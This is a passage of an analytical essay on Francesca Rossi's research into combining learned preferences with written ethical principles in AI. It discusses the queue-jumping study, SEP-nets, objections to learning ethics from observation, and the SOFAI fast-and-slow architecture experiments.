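No simple amendment to the rule fits these answers. An exception for people who don't want what the others are queuing for would cover the customer who needs a spoon, but not the diabetic, who wants to buy food like everyone else. It would also let a customer with questions about a catering order skip the queue, which only 31% accepted.

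Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same. Their verdicts were most strongly linked to this last estimate, which Awad and colleagues call universalisation and compare to Kant's test of whether an action could be open to everybody. Verdicts were also linked to estimates of the harm to people in the queue, but not to estimates of the benefit to the queue-jumper. Awad and colleagues conclude that participants considered the harm to others but not the benefit to the person cutting in. However, their test compared participants who had judged the same scenario, so it could not detect differences between scenarios. The diabetic's urgent need is the obvious reason why participants were much more willing to let her cut in than to let in the customer who wanted a sandwich.

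CP-nets were too limited for this material because every variable in a CP-net is something a person can have preferences about, and a participant has no preference about whether the scenario takes place at an airport. Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets into SEP-nets, which add variables for the scenario and for people's estimates of its consequences, either of which can affect the verdict. This qualifies the idea that a language for preferences can also express ethical principles, since here the researchers first had to add a layer for reasoning about the situation.

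For the 2024 version, Awad and colleagues tested how well SEP-nets predict a participant's verdict from the scenario and that participant's own estimates. The better of two SEP-nets was right 78.7% of the time, and the other standard methods scored between 71% and 77%, apart from XGBoost, a machine-learning method that also scored 78.7%. The SEP-net only tied with XGBoost, though Awad and colleagues describe SEP-nets as outperforming their competitors. They did not compare SEP-nets with an ordinary CP-net. The SEP-net's advantage over XGBoost is that people can read its structure.

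Going by the published shares, a program that always gave the more popular answer to each scenario would be right about 72% of the time. Using participants' estimates raises this to 78.7%, a real gain of six or seven percentage points, but a machine standing in for a person would have to produce those estimates itself.

In many of the cases, most participants accepted breaking the rule against jumping the queue, but not just because somebody wanted something. Most did not think wanting a soda was enough, even though getting one would hold up the queue for about as long as getting tap water. Participants' judgements depended on harm to others and on whether everyone could do the same, which are ethical considerations separate from the queue-jumper's wishes. The results are therefore better read as participants setting aside a rough rule for the reasons behind it than as evidence against Rossi's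 view that principles take priority over preferences. Rossi can accept this reading, and the design she proposed with Greene in 2016 already allowed for constraints that a machine could override.

Accepting it has a drawback, though. If "no cutting in line" is only a summary of deeper principles, a machine cannot respect those principles by checking its options against a list of rules. It has to predict consequences and judge whether they justify an exception, and it may do so badly. It also matters a great deal what overrides the rule. When the recommender runs at σ = 0.75, the child's enjoyment overrides a parent's limit, and nothing in the queue study supports that.

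### Can observation show what is right?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to learning ethics from people at all. No valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what people ought to do, so the fact that many people find deception unethical does not imply that deception is unethical. A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, but that premise is hard to defend when people's values include prejudice. Kim and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks.

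They argue that choosing better teachers does not solve the problem. Behavioural researchers have found that people act on biases they are unaware of, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are biased too. A designer needs principles from outside the examples to decide which examples are good enough to learn from.

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter way of combining principles and learning than Rossi's group used. They take principles from moral philosophy, write them in formal logic, and derive from each one a factual claim that must be true if a planned action is to be ethical. Machine learning may help to establish whether the claim is true, but it "does none of the normative work". This approach differs most clearly from the queue study on universalisation. In that study, Awad and colleagues measured whether people ask "what if everyone did that?" and how far the answer sways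 them. Kim and colleagues treat a question of this kind as a test that an action must pass even if nobody thinks to ask it.

The objection is weaker against the recommender than it first appears, because the system takes its instructions from a parent, who has the authority to decide what a young child watches. The ethical premise that a recommender should respect a parent's limits comes from the designer, not the data. Those limits may still be bigoted or silly, whether the system learns them from examples or the parent writes them down as rules.

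Noothigattu and colleagues are more exposed to this problem because they want agents to learn society's constraints by watching how its members behave. If most drivers go slightly over the speed limit, an agent that watches them will learn to do the same. In the 2022 version of their study, Awad and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that their work describes what people think is right, not what is right. The problem returns when they propose building the same flexibility into machines. They also have the more modest aim of helping machines work with people by anticipating their judgements, which requires only knowing what people think is right.

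Rossi warned in 2016 that a machine that learns by watching people could miss basic principles, because people rarely demonstrate a principle they are rarely tempted to break, and the machine may never encounter it. The recommender that chose its own questions had a similar problem, and choosing them at random largely fixed it. Kim and colleagues' objection would hold even if the machine had seen everything, because it cannot learn from more data which behaviour deserves to be copied. Both concerns support writing at least some principles by hand, but only Kim and colleagues' implies that learned limits always need approval from outside the data.

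But their own solution also needs a source of principles. They briefly explain why the principles they chose are reasonable and refer readers elsewhere for a full defence, and philosophers disagree about such principles much as other people do.

### Who chooses the principles

In January 2017 Rossi was optimistic about where the principles would come from. She proposed that people write down the relevant values for every job and task (Conn, 2017, *Francesca Rossi Interview*). Researchers could then work out how to build a system that embodies "these values that we all agree on". The following month, *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) included her remark along with doubts from two other computer scientists. Stefano Ermon of Stanford expected people from different cultures and backgrounds to have very different opinions about what the values are. Roman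 Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that humanity has no agreed set of values, and that even the parts people agree on change over time.

Rossi was talking about systems that assist doctors and other professionals, so her remark is more modest than it looks out of context. A profession can often agree on a code of conduct even when humanity cannot agree on ethics. But people who agree on a rule may still disagree about how it applies to a particular case. Few rules are as familiar and uncontroversial as queuing, yet participants in the queue study split almost evenly over an airport passenger who had left a jacket at the check-in counter.

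By September 2019 Rossi was treating the question of where values and ethical constraints come from as unsolved. In *AI Ethics* (Rossi 2019), the slides for a talk in Milan, she calls it the "elephant in the room" and answers it with a "multi-stakeholder approach". Rossi and Mattei had already suggested who would take part: consumer associations, civil society groups, researchers who compare cultures, policy makers and the communities that a system affects, with scientific societies helping to lead the discussion. They also asked how a system's limits could change along with the society around it.

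Involving the people affected is a sensible answer to the worry that a few engineers will impose their own values, but it does not settle how to resolve disagreements among those people. They will rank the possible principles differently, and some procedure will have to combine their rankings into one decision. Rossi's second premise is that combining people's preferences can give an unethical result, and this also applies to their preferences about principles.

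## Combining rules with learning, from two-system designs to language models

Rossi recommends combining rules with learning, but neither system in her 2018 paper with Mattei does so. The CP-net procedure uses written rules for both preferences and ethical principles, and the film recommender learns both from examples. Rossi and Mattei point out that using the same form for both makes the designer's job easier, because the two rankings are then easy to compare and combine. They list mixed systems as an open challenge. A designer might want rules for the ethical limits and learning for the goal, or the reverse, and would then need a way to measure how far a learned model deviates from a set of rules.

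Combining rules with learned preferences is simple when the rules are absolute, because the program can remove every forbidden option and use the learned model to rank the rest. It is harder when principles come in degrees. Suppose a parent's rule is that war films are "better avoided", and a learned model predicts that the child would give one 4.6 stars. Neither the rule nor the model determines how high a predicted rating must be to outweigh the rule.

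Rossi and Mattei add that a system made of ethically bounded parts may not be ethically bounded as a whole. For example, one hospital program might release a patient's postcode and another the patient's date of birth. Each release could be harmless alone, but together they could identify the patient.

### Two designs from 2019

In 2019 Rossi began to look for an answer in the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who divides human thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, intuitive and sometimes wrong, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Some tasks, such as reading, move from System 2 to System 1 with practice.

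In the keynote abstract *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) compare machine learning to System 1 and symbolic reasoning to System 2. They assert that learned systems perform well but explain their decisions poorly and may break norms absent from their data, while symbolic systems can explain their choices but are slower and less flexible. They write that in people, System 2 also checks the ethics of System 1, which would otherwise act on intuition and preference alone. By analogy, a machine would learn preferences from data and handle ethics with logic, and the logical part would gradually produce training examples for the learned part. For example, a car's learned part might propose driving at 60 past a school because its passenger is usually in a hurry. The logical part would reject the proposal, and after enough rejections the learned part would propose 30.

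Rossi and Loreggia ask whether this design would be the best way to combine preferences and principles. They also ask whether a machine needs slow thinking at all, since its fast part could create its own training examples by simulating decisions.

The analogy with people is shaky. Most people recoil from cruelty without deliberating, and they also use slow reasoning to talk themselves into things they know are wrong. So it isn't obvious that ethics belongs to System 2.

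In her Milan slides from September 2019, Rossi divides the work differently. Preferences, ethical principles and value alignment each get a slow symbolic version and a fast learned one. The symbolic versions work out whether one option is preferred to another, which choice is most ethical and, for value alignment, how far the preferences are from the principles. The fast models learn from these answers and eventually handle about 95% of decisions, the same share that Rossi and her colleagues attribute to System 1 in humans. When a fast model's confidence is too low, the machine goes back to the symbolic version.

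Rossi's group had already built something close to one part of this architecture, the CPMetric network, which learned from exact calculations to predict distances. She listed the full architecture under "What next?", along with the problem of deciding when the slow part should activate and override the fast one.

In the keynote design, logic checks what the learned part proposes. In the Milan design, a learned model also makes most of the ethical judgements, and the written principles are used to train it and to decide cases where its confidence is low. The Milan design is faster, but nobody can trace how a learned ethics model reached a judgement, and a confidence threshold catches mistakes only when the model's confidence is low. If no school bus appeared in the training cases, the model might approve overtaking one with high confidence.

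### The SOFAI experiments

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, including Rossi, say they believe that integrating machine learning with symbolic methods is "the most promising" way to give AI the abilities it lacks. On ethics they only ask questions, including which capabilities moral judgement needs and whether particular ethical theories are tied to System 1 or System 2. But they suggest that a machine should switch to slow thinking when the fast part finds no solution, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when somebody will want an explanation. Many ethical decisions meet the last two conditions.

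The group then built SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), an architecture in which a fast solver responds to every problem using past experience. A metacognitive module, which monitors the system's own decision-making, either accepts the fast solver's proposal or calls a slow solver.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested SOFAI on finding routes through ten grids. Each grid had 18 penalised cells and four penalised types of move, all chosen at random. The system lost 4 points for every move and 50 for every constraint it broke, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. It started without information about the constraints or the goal's position, and one move in ten could go in an unintended direction.

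The module considers calling the slow solver if the current route is going worse than usual or if its trust in the fast solver is too low. Trust is the lower of two numbers: the fast solver's confidence in its proposal, and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. If there is enough time, the module then applies this test, apart from an occasional random choice:

call the slow solver if R_slow − R_fast ≥ T_slow / T_left − f

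R_slow and R_fast are the rewards the module predicts for the slow and fast solvers. T_slow is the time the slow solver usually takes, and T_left is the time remaining. The correction f comes from reflection, in which the module replays recent routes using only the slow solver. If the replays turn out better than the original routes, the module calls the slow solver more readily.

The results below are averages over 500 routes on each grid, with a fast solver that made a quarter of its moves at random.

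| Solver | Time per route | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI found better routes than either solver and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised a "risk aversion" setting from its lowest to its highest value, the module called the slow solver more often, which cut the average number of broken constraints per route from 1.75 to 0.94.

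The experiment tested efficiency and adherence to constraints, not ethics. The constraints were random cells and moves, so the system never had to work out what a moral rule means or whether it applies. Even at the most cautious setting, SOFAI broke almost one constraint per route, which would be unacceptable for anything like Rossi's hard ethical laws. The paper claims only that this kind of design may offer a way to achieve value alignment. Its example is a person whose System 2 overrides an impulse to eat a large piece of cake, which is a matter of prudence more than morality.

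The experiment also did not combine rules with learning, because its slow solver did not reason from written rules. The solver was a psychological model of choice, the same kind that Rossi and her co-authors used in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*. Its attention shifted between reaching the goal and avoiding penalties, and it judged each move by scores from reinforcement learning.

SOFAI's advantage also depended on the set-up. In further runs that penalised three types of move instead of four, the slow solver alone broke 0.38 constraints per route, while SOFAI broke 0.66 with the fast solver used in the table. SOFAI did better than the slow solver only when the fast solver made no random moves, in which case SOFAI broke 0.09 constraints per route.

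An earlier version of the experiment looked for human-like behaviour. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, found that SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more often after about 450 of 1,000 routes, which resembles a person acquiring a skill. They also report that SOFAI's routes were closer to human ones than the fast solver's were, but the "human" routes came from the psychological model that served as SOFAI's slow solver rather than from people.

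A planning experiment is much better evidence for combining rules with learning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model trained on planning problems as the fast solver and a symbolic planner called LPG as the slow one. On 600 standard problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, the language model alone produced correct plans 71% of the time. LPG alone always found a correct plan, but only 46% of its plans were as short as possible. Together they solved every problem, and 76% of the plans were as short as possible. The combination took an average of 2.4 seconds per problem, compared with 0.7 for LPG alone.

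### Rossi's position since 2022

In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Rossi answered the question she and Loreggia had left open. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she said that she did not think machines could acquire human values from data alone or from rules alone. She said rules are too brittle and incomplete, while data can miss "some rule that is obvious but doesn't show up in the data". She also said that large language models wrote better English than she did but sometimes produced ethically unacceptable text. She thought it would be hard to set boundaries on such a system by learning from data alone.

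She argued for explicit knowledge partly because it is efficient. A child who knows what a horse is can learn what a zebra is from one phrase, "a horse with stripes", without seeing thousands of pictures. Similarly, a principle such as "don't read other people's letters" can cover many cases that nobody has to demonstrate.

Rossi has since continued to work on SOFAI and value alignment. In the abstract of an invited talk, Rossi (2024) discusses SOFAI's results and proposes using the theory of fast and slow thinking to design a "value-based" environment in which humans and machines make decisions together. Her IBM Research profile still lists preferences, constraint reasoning and value alignment among her interests.

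The slow solver has changed most. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering, so both solvers are now learned. The rules are in the checker. When the fast model gets something wrong, the checker lists the errors and the model tries again, up to 15 times. The system calls the reasoning model only if the fast model still fails.

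One of the tasks was to colour a network of 25 points so that no two connected points had the same colour. The combined system solved 42% of these problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%. The combined system also repaired 70% of faulty programs in Python and 73% in C++, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model. Both models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, and the reasoning model did not get the checker's feedback when it worked alone. The comparison therefore shows how useful accurate feedback is, but little about what stronger reasoning models can do.

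None of the tasks involved ethics, and the method would be hard to transfer to ethics because it needs a reliable checker. A program can count how many connected points share a colour, run a repaired program on test cases, or simulate a plan to see if it reaches the goal. No comparable test exists for whether a reply to a grieving customer is honest and kind, so somebody would have to write one or use another model to judge the reply.

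Fabiano and colleagues make the most direct connection between SOFAI and Rossi's earlier work on ethics, but only as a plan, and they report no experiment on it. They suggest that a language model could be the fast solver while other solvers supply information about values, either as explicit knowledge added to the model's instructions or as data for further training. They also argue for keeping the metacognitive module separate from the language model, partly because such models are "not easy to govern".

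In public Rossi has talked more about governance. On ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast on AI in healthcare, she attributed most risks of generative AI to the technology's limitations and to misuse, such as letting a system act autonomously when a person should oversee it. She used "principles" to mean those that companies and governments publish, and said developers need them in a more concrete form, such as risk assessments and software tools. She did not mention the distinction between preferences and ethical principles, or the need to combine rules with learning. The omission is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because the hosts mostly asked about careers, regulation and professional societies.

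As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Rossi also chaired a panel on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025), the panel had 24 members, surveyed 475 researchers and covered 17 topics, including AI reasoning. The panel's report is a collective document, so it is not conclusive evidence of what Rossi herself now thinks about symbolic methods.

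### Teaching written principles to language models

A machine that follows the rule "don't lie" must first recognise a lie. In 2016, Greene, Rossi and their co-authors suspected that this would take something like general intelligence. Large language models can now often do it. For example, if a man has read an email but replies that he never received it, a current model will recognise the lie and explain why it is one.

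Language models make written principles far more practical and remove one reason for translating them into logic. A CP-net needs a feature for each thing it covers, whereas a language model can apply "slow down where children may be about" to a playground, a school bus or an ice-cream van without anyone listing them.

A model that can recognise a lie may still tell one, so it must also act on the principle. Fabiano and colleagues suggest two methods, both of which can start from a written principle such as "don't lie". A designer can add the principle to the model's instructions, or train the model on replies that people have labelled as honest or dishonest.

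Explicit principles are useful in either approach. If data can miss an obvious rule, as Rossi says, someone who has written the rule down can notice that it is missing and add it.

It is still an open question whether the machine also needs symbolic reasoning. People write the principle, but a trained model acts from learned tendencies rather than deriving its actions from the principle by logic. This resembles Rossi's Milan design, which uses explicit ethics to train a fast model, but here the model has no symbolic version to fall back on when its confidence is low. Rossi thinks a principle should override a user's wishes, and nothing in such a model guarantees that it will.

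In her 2022 interview with Carnegie Council, Rossi said that it is difficult to make a system robust by relying only on data. In a robust system, she said, a small change to the input should not cause a big change in the output. Without that robustness, a model could follow a principle when it answers a request and ignore it when the user rephrases the request.

Such lapses would be a reason to check the model from outside, but a second language model or a person could do that instead of a logic program. Symbolic rules have trouble with new situations, as Rossi acknowledged in 2016. The SOFAI experiments don't include a fair test, which would train one model on written principles, pair it with a symbolic checker in some runs and a language-model checker in others, and count the ethical violations.

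Whether to enforce a principle with a symbolic check or rely on a model's learned values probably depends on the principle. When a program can measure everything a rule mentions, as with a maximum dose or a film's age rating, a symbolic check is exact and takes little compute, and it would be odd to rely on the model's values instead. To enforce "don't lie", the symbolic checker would first need a language model to identify the lies, and it would miss any lie that model missed, however sound its logic.
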